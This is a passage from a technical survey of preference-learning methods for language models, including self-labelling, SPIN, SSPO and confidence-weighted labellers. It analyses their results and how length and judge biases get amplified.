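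M_t − M_{t−1} = M_{t−1}, and so M_t = 2M_{t−1}.

The total margin doubles each round, so after three rounds it is eight times its original size. In the formula for the optimal policy, a reward gap of r produces a log-ratio gap of r/β. Doubling the log-ratio gap therefore has the same effect as halving β while keeping the reward learned from the seed set, and three rounds have the same effect as dividing β by eight.

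The result depends on which model is the reference. If each round restarts from the SFT model and uses it as the reference, the prediction is σ(M_t) and the loss is lowest at M_t = M_{t−1}, so the policy reproduces the previous round's margins rather than increasing them.

Suppose that seed training has left the policy with a margin of 0.5 in favour of the summary that mentions the girl, as in the earlier worked example. It has also picked up a slight and mistaken preference for padding, worth 0.1 between two other summaries. With β = 0.1 and exact soft labels, the margins and the probabilities they imply develop as follows:

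| | Correct preference | Mistaken preference |
|---|---|---|
| After seed training | 0.5 (62%) | 0.1 (52%) |
| After round 1 | 1.0 (73%) | 0.2 (55%) |
| After round 2 | 2.0 (88%) | 0.4 (60%) |
| After round 3 | 4.0 (98%) | 0.8 (69%) |

The order of the answers never changes, so the policy is no better at judging them after three rounds than before, but its writing does change. After a few hundred steps of DPO, the policy still writes mostly like the SFT model, and a larger margin makes it more likely to write the answers it already ranks higher. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of change sharpening. It suggests that models often have "hidden knowledge" because they can tell good answers from bad ones but have difficulty generating the answers they would score highest. Reward models are useful because of a similar gap between judging and writing.

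If magnifying the seed lesson explains the gains, then magnifying it by other means should also work. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, provide such a test. They take the weights of an SFT model, θ₀, and of the same model after DPO, θ₁, and extend the change between them:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀).

This requires no new answers, labels or training. For small changes, log-probabilities move roughly in proportion to the weights, so the step enlarges every margin. Zheng and colleagues applied it to a Mistral-based model trained on parts of UltraFeedback. With 20% of the labels, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% that DPO reached with all the labels. With 5%, or about 3,000 labels, it rose from 9.1% to 14.7%, close to SPA's result with 2,000 labels.

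The method used an outside reward model to choose α, and the gains were uneven. With 40% of the labels, extrapolation reached only 16.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the quality of the direction matters, and they warn that extrapolation amplifies spurious features such as length. Their result nevertheless suggests that much of SPA's gain doesn't depend on the model's own labels being informative, because DPO on a small seed set stops early and going further in the same direction helps.

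Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment without any seed labels, and it supports the same conclusion. They used Mistral 7B Instruct as the initial policy and the pretrained Mistral 7B as the labelling reference, so the implicit reward measured the changes from instruction tuning. SPA raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.1% to 11.6% and the raw win rate from 6.3% to 9.8%. The method magnifies the difference between the policy and the reference, whether or not that difference came from preference labels.

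Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that when a model repeatedly labels its own answers, the influence of a poor initial model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples. In their analysis, however, an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, so the "optimal" answer is the one that is already most likely under that policy. They count a single round as a failure if the updated policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the policy will become consistent with itself, which can happen even if its preferences are bad. The reward they use also corresponds to the labelling rule with no reference, the weakest of the four that Kim and colleagues tried.

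### What hard labels and new prompts change

SPA mostly uses hard labels, so a pair with a predicted probability of 51% gets the same label as one with 99%. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so how far the margin grows depends on the learning rate and the number of steps rather than on the policy's confidence. DPO also gives every pair the same gradient weight at the start of each round, because the policy is then identical to its reference. Hard labels therefore magnify weak preferences proportionally more than strong ones. In the example above, the mistaken preference of 0.1 could grow as large as the correct one of 0.5.

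Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, trace the declining returns of self-labelling to this overconfidence. When two answers are about equally good, a forced choice is mostly noise, and the next round trains on it as if it were true. Their remedy is to rank the answers with both the current model and the previous one and to measure how consistently the two agree. With a consistency rate of C, the loss becomes

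C · L(label) + (1 − C) · L(label reversed),

where L is the DPO loss. At C = 0.8, the best margin for a pair is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, so it can no longer grow without limit. SPA's smoothing works the same way and caps the margin at log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, but only for a tenth of the pairs.

SPA finds those pairs by approximating a more strongly trained model. It extrapolates from the reference model's predictions through the current policy's and selects the pairs on which the extrapolated prediction is least confident. Both methods can detect unstable labels, but they can't detect a mistake that successive models share, because those models will produce the same wrong label, and with more confidence the longer the mistake has been growing.

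The seed set contains no labels for new prompts, so the policy's labels for them reflect how it generalises from the prompts it has seen. Training on these labels extends what it learned from the 2,000 seed pairs to topics they may have missed. Random errors also partly cancel, because one network has to fit tens of thousands of self-labels together. This improves on merely amplifying the policy's existing preferences, and it could also make the policy better at judging answers. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if the policy slightly favours padding on most prompts, 58,000 self-labels will teach padding more reliably than the 2,000 seed pairs did.

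### Correcting for length and replaying labelled pairs

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the implicit reward to further improve models that have already been through DPO on all of UltraFeedback, rather than to reduce the number of labels needed. In each round of its method, DICE, the policy writes 16 answers to every prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest scores form the pair.

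The first is a length penalty. The score of an answer is

β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − α|y|,

where |y| is its length in characters. Chen and colleagues choose α to make the chosen and rejected answers as similar in length as possible. Without the penalty, the chosen answers in their Zephyr experiment were 1,031 characters longer on average. With α = 0.023, the difference was 21. UltraFeedback's own pairs show almost no difference in length, so the policy had acquired a much stronger preference for long answers than its labels contained, although picking extremes from 16 samples also exaggerates it.

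DICE also mixes some of the original labelled pairs into each round's data, a technique called experience replay. These pairs pull the policy back toward judgements from outside the model. The best share of original pairs was half for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3 8B.

The labels also compare the policy with its immediate predecessor instead of the SFT model. In the idealized calculation, each round then adds the same amount to the total margin, because the labels only reproduce the previous step. The margin grows to two, three and four times its original size, while SPA's grows to two, four and eight times. With exact soft labels, both references would rank every pair identically, so SPA's better results with the SFT model as reference must come from imperfect training. The SFT reference probably helps because the difference from the SFT model still includes the seed training, while the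 difference between two recent models reflects only the latest self-labels.

Chen and colleagues report these length-controlled and raw win rates (%):

| | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO on UltraFeedback | 12.7 / 10.7 | 18.2 / 15.5 |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.0 / 17.7 | 25.1 / 25.8 |
| DICE, round 2 | 20.7 / 20.2 | 27.6 / 31.0 |
| DICE, round 3 | 14.0 / 15.3 | 20.6 / 26.2 |

Both models gained eight or nine points over two rounds, then lost most of that gain in a third. DICE used the same prompts in every round, and Chen and colleagues suspect that new prompts would reduce the drop. More training on the labelled pairs did not work as well as training on new answers. For Zephyr, one more pass of ordinary DPO raised the length-controlled win rate to 13.4%, and a further pass lowered it to 5.0%.

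Zephyr's results depended heavily on the length penalty. In a first round without replay, the length-controlled win rate was 13.3% with no penalty and 18.9% with the chosen penalty. Doubling that penalty shortened the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

Zephyr, trained with all its labels and two rounds of DICE, reached 20.7%, compared with 15.4% for SPA. The methods differ in several respects, but the comparison suggests that a full set of labels still helps when both models train on their own answers.

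Chen and colleagues also tested how well the implicit reward ranks answers. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A reward model trained on the same labels agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons 65.6%. These results contradict those of Lin and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues, who found that explicit reward models do better. However, the 500 pairs came from DICE's training data, which consists of the answers that the length-penalized implicit reward scored furthest apart, so the test measured the implicit reward where it was most confident. A fair comparison would use random pairs, or the pairs that each reward model scores furthest apart.

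*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) also begins with a full labelled set, but uses the implicit reward to filter it. After an initial round of DPO, SeRA keeps the 70% of labelled pairs in which the chosen answer's implicit reward most exceeds the rejected answer's, and fills the remaining 30% with self-labelled pairs. From the third round on, it averages the implicit rewards from the last two rounds to reduce the influence of peculiarities of any one round.

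Ko and colleagues ran experiments with human labels, using the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and Claude 3 as the judge. On the Anthropic data, repeated DPO on all the labelled pairs had a win rate of 63.0%. Filtering alone raised it to 65.4%, and adding self-labelled pairs raised it to 66.1%. On the Reddit summaries, the figures were 59.6%, 61.0% and 62.7%. Self-labelling therefore added less than two points on either dataset when labels were plentiful. In a separate test, adding self-labelled pairs helped until there were twice as many as in the original dataset, but results were slightly worse with three times as many.

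Filtering by margin removes many wrong labels, and SeRA's lead over plain DPO grew when Ko and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the labels. But a small or negative margin can also mean that the label is right and the policy hasn't learned it yet, and those are the pairs that would correct the policy most. If labellers from a minority group consistently disagree with the rest, their labels are among the first the filter removes.

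### Judging by prompt

The best-known method of this kind, from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), has the policy grade its own answers instead of using the implicit reward. The grading prompt lists five criteria, each worth one point: being relevant, covering most of the question, being useful, being clear and well organized, and showing expertise. The policy writes a short justification and then a score.

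The seed data come from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had an earlier model evaluate human-written answers and kept the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking. They thus used the human preferences to teach the model to grade answers, rather than as DPO pairs.

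In each round, the policy generates four answers to every new prompt and scores each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a pair, unless they tie. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% after fine-tuning to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second.

Yuan and colleagues emphasise that the judge improved too. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, even though the new pairs contained no examples of grading. We wouldn't expect this gain from magnification alone, but it is much smaller than the rise from 65.1% to 78.7% that came from the human-ranked grading examples. The test also used human-written answers, so it didn't measure how well the policy graded its own answers as they changed.

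The average answer grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552 characters, and the paper predates the length-controlled win rate. It is somewhat reassuring that in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the authors preferred later models to the SFT baseline by growing margins. Scores on several knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell. On the hard part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the score dropped from 57.5 to 53.1 over the two rounds.

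The system also relied on two outside models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had aligned with more than a million annotations, wrote the new prompts. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the latest answers with the previous ones to decide when training should stop. An outside judge is a sensible safeguard against a policy that drifts toward its own preferences, but the experiment therefore doesn't show what happens without one.

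Grading by prompt also requires a more capable model than computing an implicit reward does. Kim and colleagues used the seed labels to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between answers by prompt. After three rounds, the model reached only 9.3%, hardly above DPO on the seed set. Chen and colleagues tried Yuan and colleagues' prompt on their two models. Zephyr's length-controlled rate rose from 12.7% to 15.4% and then fell to 14.1%, while Llama 3's reached 21.8% after two rounds and fell to 16.9% after the third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a grade from 0 to 5 is too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good.

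### When the raw win rate pulls ahead

The two AlpacaEval win rates provide a simple check on what self-labelling has magnified. The table compares each model before self-labelling, when it had been trained only with DPO on labelled pairs, with the final result its developers reported.

| Run | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| SPA, Mistral 7B | 9.0 → 15.4 | 7.7 → 21.1 |
| SPA, Phi-2 | 7.0 → 9.1 | 5.7 → 9.4 |
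| SPA, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.2 → 25.0 | 25.4 → 34.8 |
| SPA, Phi-3 14B | 27.7 → 28.8 | 22.1 → 24.1 |
| DICE, Zephyr 7B | 12.7 → 20.7 | 10.7 → 20.2 |
| DICE, Llama 3 8B | 18.2 → 27.6 | 15.5 → 31.0 |

The raw rate rose more than the length-controlled rate in every run. The clearest case is SPA on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the raw rate rose by more than nine points and the length-controlled rate by less than one, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from the judge favoring longer answers. Mistral's length-controlled gain of 6.4 points is substantial but less than half of its raw gain of 13.5.

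Mistral's answers grew longer at each stage of training. They averaged 901 characters after SFT, 1,802 after DPO on the seed set, and 2,150 and 2,749 after the first two rounds of SPA. Kim and colleagues had capped the answers in the self-made pairs at 300 tokens, or about 900 characters by their estimate, so the policy's answers were eventually around three times as long as any it had trained on in those rounds. DPO had exaggerated a difference between chosen and rejected answers, as it did with Geng and colleagues' section headings. Answers cut off at the cap may also have given the policy fewer examples of where to stop.

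Between the second and third rounds, Mistral's raw win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%, while its length-controlled win rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. The fall is within the benchmark's margin of error, but a developer looking only at the raw rate would have thought the round had improved the model. When the raw rate rises and the length-controlled rate falls, it makes sense to stop, or to go back a round and correct the labels for length.

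Penalizing length does not always help. When Kim and colleagues added a length penalty in the second round, answers became 11% shorter, but the length-controlled win rate also fell from 16.2% to 14.5%. DICE's penalty helped far more, perhaps because Chen and colleagues set its strength based on the answer lengths in the preference pairs. Even with this penalty, Llama 3 8B's raw win rate ended above its length-controlled one. Other traits are harder to measure than length. If the model increasingly favored lists, flattery or confident wording, both win rates could rise together, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

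## Getting preferences from example answers and unpaired data

When a policy labels its own answers, nothing outside the policy corrects its mistakes. Most developers already have example answers from supervised fine-tuning that could help correct those mistakes. But this data has only one answer per prompt, so to use it for preference training, a developer has to either generate a worse answer to pair with each example or find a way to judge each example without a comparison.

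### Pairing examples with the model's own answers

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, get the worse answer from the model they are training. Their method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), repeats four steps:

1. Have the current model answer prompts from the SFT dataset.
2. Mark the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's answer as rejected.
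3. Train the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, using a frozen copy from the start of the round as the reference.
4. Return to step 1 with the new model.

SPIN assumes that the example answer is better than the model's own, without anyone comparing the two. The experiments started with a Mistral 7B model after SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chat conversations, and reused 50,000 prompts from that training. One prompt was a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The SFT model made up exact figures, including 55% by car, while the example answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and suggested buses. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer also began with a disclaimer about having no recent statistics.

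Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose from 58.1 to 63.2. By comparison, two further passes of ordinary SFT added less than a point. SFT only raises the probability of the example answers, whereas SPIN also lowers the probability of the model's own answers. After one round, the model scored about the same as Zephyr 7B, which was trained from the same SFT model with DPO on 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After two rounds, it scored higher. However, the questions in these benchmarks mostly have right answers, so the scores are little evidence of which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

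The gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 1.3 in the second and about 1.0 in the last two together.

### Why the loop stops

If the model's answers follow exactly the same distribution as the examples, the two will have the same average implicit reward however the next round changes the model. The average margin between them is therefore zero. Since the DPO loss is convex in the margin, its average can't be lower than its value at zero margin, which is log 2, or about 0.69. The current model starts the round at that loss, so training can't lower it.

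Chen and colleagues also derive where each round leads if training finds the exact optimum. The rejected answers and the reference both come from the current model p_t, so Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy becomes

p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · [p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x)]^(1/β),

where p_data is the distribution of the examples. Taking logarithms shows how quickly the model approaches the examples. Apart from a normalizing constant, each round multiplies the gap log(p_t / p_data) by 1 − 1/β. At β = 2 the gap halves every round, and at β = 1 it vanishes in one. At β = 0.1 the factor is −9, so an exact optimizer would overshoot the examples and end up further away each time. The matching point is therefore where SPIN can rest, but nothing guarantees that it gets there. Real training stops far short of the exact optimum, which helps, and Chen and colleagues recommend a larger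 β as the model gets close.

The SPIN paper acknowledges that a fixed set of examples limits how good the model can become. The limit is low in one respect, because SPIN aims to reproduce the examples' faults as well. If a tenth of the example summaries leave out the main point of the post, the ideal SPIN model leaves it out a tenth of the time. A few comparisons would teach the model to leave it out less often. The assumed labels also become less accurate as training succeeds. Once the model writes as well as the examples do, an example is the better of the two answers only about half the time, but SPIN still marks it as chosen.

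How good the model can become depends on who wrote the examples. Chen and colleagues describe their target as human data, although they mention that OpenAI's models produced UltraChat. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, created the dataset by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one of them playing the user. ChatGPT therefore wrote both the questions and the answers, apart from passages of web text quoted in some prompts. The statement in the Southampton example about having no access to current data is also typical of a chatbot.

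SPIN would work the same way with human-written answers. But in the published comparison with DPO, SPIN learned from ChatGPT's answers and DPO from GPT-4's ratings, so both relied on OpenAI's models. The comparison doesn't show that a model can match preference training using only its own samples and human-written answers.

### A variant with a replay buffer

With SPIN, developers must generate a whole round of rejected answers before training on any of them, and the answers become outdated as the model changes. SAPO, the method introduced in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), generates them during training instead. It takes a stretch from the middle of an example answer and rewrites it using a running average of recent policies, which changes more smoothly than the latest policy. The rejected answer therefore differs from the chosen one only in the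 middle. The pairs go into a replay buffer, a queue that drops its oldest entries, and training draws from it at random, favouring the pairs it has used least.

Yin and colleagues report that with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, SAPO matches or beats DPO and outperforms SPIN. They say it does not depend on a reward model or teacher model. However, their 7,600 examples are the chosen answers from a preference dataset in which language models wrote the answers and GPT-4 Turbo assessed them. SAPO therefore still benefits from GPT-4 Turbo's judgements, even though it ignores the rejected answers.

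### Judging one answer at a time

SPIN treats all example answers as good, although some are better than others. Semi-supervised preference optimization (SSPO), a method from Lee and colleagues, uses a small set of labelled pairs to decide whether each unpaired answer is good enough to count as a winner.

The score comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x),

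where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, which is 10 here. No separate reward model exists, so "fitting the reward" means training the policy itself. On a labelled pair, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − Δ),

with a margin Δ of 2 by which the winner should lead.

Next, SSPO needs a cut-off. It estimates how the winners' scores and the losers' scores are distributed by placing a small bell curve on each observed score and adding the curves up, a technique called kernel density estimation. It then searches for the threshold δ that minimizes

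P(win) · (share of winners below δ) + P(lose) · (share of losers above δ).

This is the expected rate of mistakes. Lee and colleagues assume that an unpaired answer is equally likely to be a winner or a loser, so the best threshold normally lies where the two curves cross. They re-estimate the threshold for each small batch of training data and smooth the estimates with a running average.

An unpaired answer that scores above δ gets the pseudo-label "winning", and one that scores below gets "losing". The loss treats the answer as if it were compared with an imaginary one with a score of exactly δ. For a pseudo-winner with score r, the loss is −log σ(r − δ) up to a constant factor, so training makes the answer more likely. For a pseudo-loser, the loss is −log σ(δ − r), so training makes the answer less likely.

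Suppose that the threshold δ is −7. An answer that scores −6.5 is a pseudo-winner, and its gradient has a weight of σ(−0.5), or 0.38. An answer that scores −12 is a pseudo-loser with a weight of σ(−5), or less than 0.01. The weight is largest at the threshold, where the pseudo-label is most likely to be wrong. Lee and colleagues say that answers far above the threshold receive a strong signal, but their formula gives those answers a small weight.

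The total loss gives the labelled pairs a weight of γ and the pseudo-labelled answers a weight of 1 − γ. γ starts at 1 and decays exponentially to a minimum equal to the labelled pairs' share of the data, which is 2.9% for 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers. At the decay rate used for Mistral with 611 pairs, γ takes about 700 steps to fall to 0.5 and about 3,600 to reach the minimum. This schedule is meant to let the policy learn to tell winners from losers before it relies on its own labels. It contributes little, though, since keeping γ at 0.5 throughout lowered Mistral's length-controlled win rate only from 26.7% to 26.0%.

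### What SSPO achieved

The labelled pairs came from UltraFeedback, so GPT-4 had labelled them, and the unpaired answers came from UltraChat. Lee and colleagues compared SSPO with six other methods, including DPO and the self-labelling method SPA. These are the length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Method | Mistral 7B, 611 pairs | Mistral 7B, 6,113 pairs | Llama 3 8B, 611 pairs | Llama 3 8B, 6,113 pairs |
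|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| Best of the six | 18.2 | 19.1 | 14.9 | 16.7 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 20.7 |

With 611 labels, Mistral trained with SSPO scored slightly higher than the 26.2% SPA reached with all 61,135. Its raw win rate was 18.1%, well below its length-controlled rate, so it did not win by writing longer answers. SSPO also doesn't need to generate new answers, and one pass over the data took 2.7 hours on two graphics cards.

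With Llama 3, SSPO tied with the best alternative when trained on 611 pairs and outperformed the alternatives with 6,113. However, Sun and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both measured Llama 3 8B Instruct at about 24% before any preference training, which is higher than every Llama figure in the table. The table has no row for the untrained models, so it is hard to tell whether the training made Llama worse or the evaluation used different settings.

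Lee and colleagues write that SSPO beats every baseline across all models, data sizes and domains, but their medical experiments include exceptions. Given 1,093 labelled pairs, a Mistral-based medical model reached 7.6% with SSPO and 8.7% with DPO. SSPO again came second with ten times as many pairs.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lee and colleagues present SSPO as resting on a theorem that a threshold separating winners from losers exists with high probability. The theorem assumes that winners' scores average μ_w and losers' scores μ_l, and that neither distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution with spread σ_w or σ_l. If t₁ and t₂ are distances that satisfy

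n · [exp(−t₁² / 2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ_w²)] ≤ α,

then with probability at least 1 − α, a threshold at μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂ has all n losers on one side and all n winners on the other.

The equation for the threshold implies that the two means are t₁ + t₂ apart. To see how far that is, take n = 611, α = 0.05 and the same spread σ for both groups. The smallest possible gap has t₁ = t₂ = t, so that

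t = σ · √(2 log(2 × 611 / 0.05)) = σ · √(2 × 10.1) ≈ 4.5σ.

The means must be about 9σ apart. With 6,113 pairs they must be 10σ apart, because a larger sample contains more extreme scores. Collecting more labels therefore makes the condition harder to meet.

Real preference scores are far from this. Zhao and colleagues' judge ranked 73% of held-out pairs correctly. If scores were normal and independent, the means for preferred and rejected answers would be about 0.9 standard deviations apart, and even the best threshold would misclassify a third of single answers. Lee and colleagues themselves note on their conference poster that winners' and losers' rewards overlap heavily, apparently early in training. The plot illustrating the theorem in their talk uses toy data, in which the preferred answer is the shortest of ten random words and the rejected answer is the longest.

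The theorem therefore assumes almost everything that would make pseudo-labelling safe. It also covers only the labelled answers, and ChatGPT's answers in UltraChat may have quite different scores from those of the models in UltraFeedback. SSPO does not need the theorem, because some threshold minimizes errors even when the distributions overlap. But when they overlap, the pseudo-labels will often be wrong, and only experiments can show whether they help.

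A single threshold is also a problem because the overall level of the scores can differ between prompts. Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model don't fix that level. Average log-probability per token, for example, tends to be higher for a recipe than for a poem because a recipe's wording is easier to predict. This difference mostly cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but not when every response is held to the same threshold, so a dull recipe may pass as a winner while a good poem fails.

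### Recovered preferences or imitation

Lee and colleagues attribute SSPO's gains to "latent preferences" that it extracts from the unpaired answers. A simpler explanation is that the policy learned to write like ChatGPT, whose answers already reflect the many human preference labels that OpenAI paid for to train it.

An experiment in the paper's appendix separates these explanations fairly well. Lee and colleagues trained Mistral on the same labelled pairs with plain DPO or SimPO, and added the ordinary SFT loss on the same UltraChat answers. This treats every unpaired answer as good, with no threshold or pseudo-labels. The length-controlled win rates (%) were:

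| Training | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| DPO and SFT on UltraChat | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| SimPO and SFT on UltraChat | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

With 611 pairs, SSPO beats DPO by 9.7 points, and imitating the UltraChat answers accounts for 9.5 of them. SimPO is the closer comparison, because SSPO uses its loss on the labelled pairs. Compared with SimPO, imitation adds 11.9 points with 611 pairs and 9.2 with 6,113, and pseudo-labelling adds another 1.6 and 2.7. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to telling good answers from bad ones. That may be right, but these differences are a small part of the improvement.

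The plain DPO baseline also trained for far fewer steps than SSPO. At a batch size of 64, its one pass over 611 pairs takes ten steps, while SSPO's two passes over the combined data take about 670. A policy can't change much in ten steps at a low learning rate, so part of the gap is due to SSPO's longer training.

The paper's examples also look like imitation. When asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO model lists the supplies and then gives numbered steps, much like a similar UltraChat answer. Lee and colleagues credit exposure to UltraChat for the clearer structure. People often want clear structure, but it doesn't make an answer accurate. Lee and colleagues praise the SSPO model's reply about the speed of a swallow for its factual balance, but the reply gives the African swallow the European swallow's Latin name, which the DPO model got right. AlpacaEval's judge, which is also an OpenAI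 model, may be biased toward this style too.

The imitation account does not easily explain one result. In a run with 6,113 pairs, Lee and colleagues assumed that only 10% of unpaired answers were winners, which gave each pseudo-loser nine times the weight of a pseudo-winner. Most of the unpaired loss should then have made ChatGPT's answers less likely, but the win rate was 25.6%, compared with 18.0% for DPO. Assuming 90% winners gave almost the same result, 25.7%. Perhaps the pseudo-losers had little effect because they scored far below the threshold, or perhaps the labelled pairs had more effect at SSPO's higher learning rate. Shuffling the pseudo-labels would show whether they matter, and running SFT on UltraChat with no labelled pairs would show what the 611 labels contributed.

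A hospital with thousands of answers written by its own doctors could still benefit from imitating them. Adding an ordinary SFT loss on those answers to DPO would probably give it most of SSPO's benefit without a threshold. The preferences would then be those of the doctors who wrote the answers, and getting them would have taken the doctors' writing time. The hospital would still gain from labelling more pairs, since Mistral's win rate with DPO and SFT was three points higher with 6,113 labelled pairs than with 611.

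## Using a few human labels to correct many cheap ones

A developer who can afford 500 human labels can have a model label another 10,000 pairs at almost no cost. Putting all 10,500 pairs into one DPO run averages out the model's random mistakes but, as with self-labelling, does not remove a consistent bias.

### Why mixing leaves the bias in place

Suppose that each pair has one answer with a bulleted list (type A) and one in plain prose (type B), and the developer wants to know how often people prefer the list. In this invented example, an LLM judge picks the list in 62% of the 10,000 pairs, while people pick it in 50% of the 500 pairs they label. Pooling all the labels gives

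(10,000 × 62% + 500 × 50%) / 10,500 = 61.4%.

The human labels make up less than 5% of the data, so they barely change the pooled figure. With 100,000 judge labels, that figure would be 61.9%, even closer to the judge's, and its standard error would fall from about 0.5 points to 0.15. Adding judge labels reduces the noise but not the bias, so the developer ends up with a very precise estimate of the judge's preferences.

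The DPO loss is also an average over pairs, so the same thing happens in training. A policy trained on the mixture mostly learns the judge's preference for lists, and DPO can exaggerate that preference, as it did with section headings in Geng and colleagues' study. Human labels have more influence if the developer uses them to train the judge or measure its errors.

### Training a small labeller and weighting its labels

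Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, spend the human labels on a labeller. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), starts from a language model with 125 million to 500 million parameters, much smaller than the policy. They train it as a reward model on the human-labelled pairs. The labeller then scores both answers in every unlabelled pair and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO or a similar loss, and each pair's loss is multiplied by the labeller's confidence,

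C = 2 · [σ(s_w − s_l) − 0.5],

where s_w and s_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A score gap of 3 gives the pair a weight of 0.91, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.24, and a tie gives zero. Pairs that the labeller can't tell apart therefore hardly affect the policy.

The table compares CW-PO using 30% of the human labels with DPO using all of them. Each figure is the percentage of test prompts on which an outside reward model scored the policy's answer above an SFT model's.

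| Dataset | OPT 1.3B, all labels | OPT 1.3B, CW-PO | Qwen2.5 7B, all labels | Qwen2.5 7B, CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmless | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Anthropic, helpful | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Anthropic, both | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

CW-PO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. In another test, it scored 70.3% with 20% of the labels, while DPO scored 69.7% with all of them.

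Even 20% of the human labels is a lot. Afzali and colleagues give 34,000 as a fifth of the Anthropic dataset, but they removed long examples before training, which left 70,781 pairs, and a fifth of those is about 14,000. The 0.6-point lead is also too small to mean much, because each setting had one training run and the results usually had a standard deviation of between 1 and 5 points across separate thirds of the test set.

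This measure can favour a policy whose SFT model is worse, because a worse SFT model is easier to beat. The SFT models behind the CW-PO policies learned from answers chosen by the labeller, and those behind the human-label policies learned from answers chosen by people. However, when Afzali and colleagues compared the two kinds of 7-billion-parameter policy directly, the CW-PO policy got the higher reward on more than half the prompts in all four datasets. CW-PO also did better on average when GPT-4 was the judge, but for OPT 13B trained with DPO on Reddit summaries, human labels gave a win rate of 55.7% and CW-PO 52.8%.

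The labeller's choices worked better than the human ones, which is surprising because the labeller agreed with people on only 57% to 69% of pairs. An intermediate experiment suggests that most of the gain came from dropping the pairs on which the labeller was less confident. On the Anthropic data, OPT 1.3B averaged 65.7% with human labels and 66.7% with the labeller's labels on the same pairs. Keeping only the 30% of pairs on which the labeller was most confident raised the average to 70.0%. A developer could drop the same pairs from a human-labelled set. The fairest test of the labeller's judgement would give human labels the same confidence weights.

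Weighting does not correct a bias that the labeller is confident in. A labeller that strongly favours lists will be most confident when one answer has a long list and the other has none, so those pairs will get the largest weights. Afzali and colleagues saw errors pass through in this way when they deliberately corrupted some human labels by marking harmful answers as preferred. As the share of corrupted labels rose from 5% to 20%, the policy's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

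The labeller also did badly on new answers from the policy. In an online run on the Anthropic data, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached 55.1% with the labeller as judge and 85.3% with an outside reward model of about the same size. The labeller had trained only on the dataset's answers, which looked different from the policy's. CW-PO therefore suits labelling an existing collection of pairs and doesn't combine easily with sampling from the policy.

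Trained on the same labels, the small models matched the human choice 64.8% of the time as explicit reward models and 53.8% of the time through DPO's implicit reward, so the explicit reward model is clearly the better labeller for networks this small. The explicit model's accuracy rose with the share of human labels up to about 30–40% and then stopped improving.

### Reading preferences from activations

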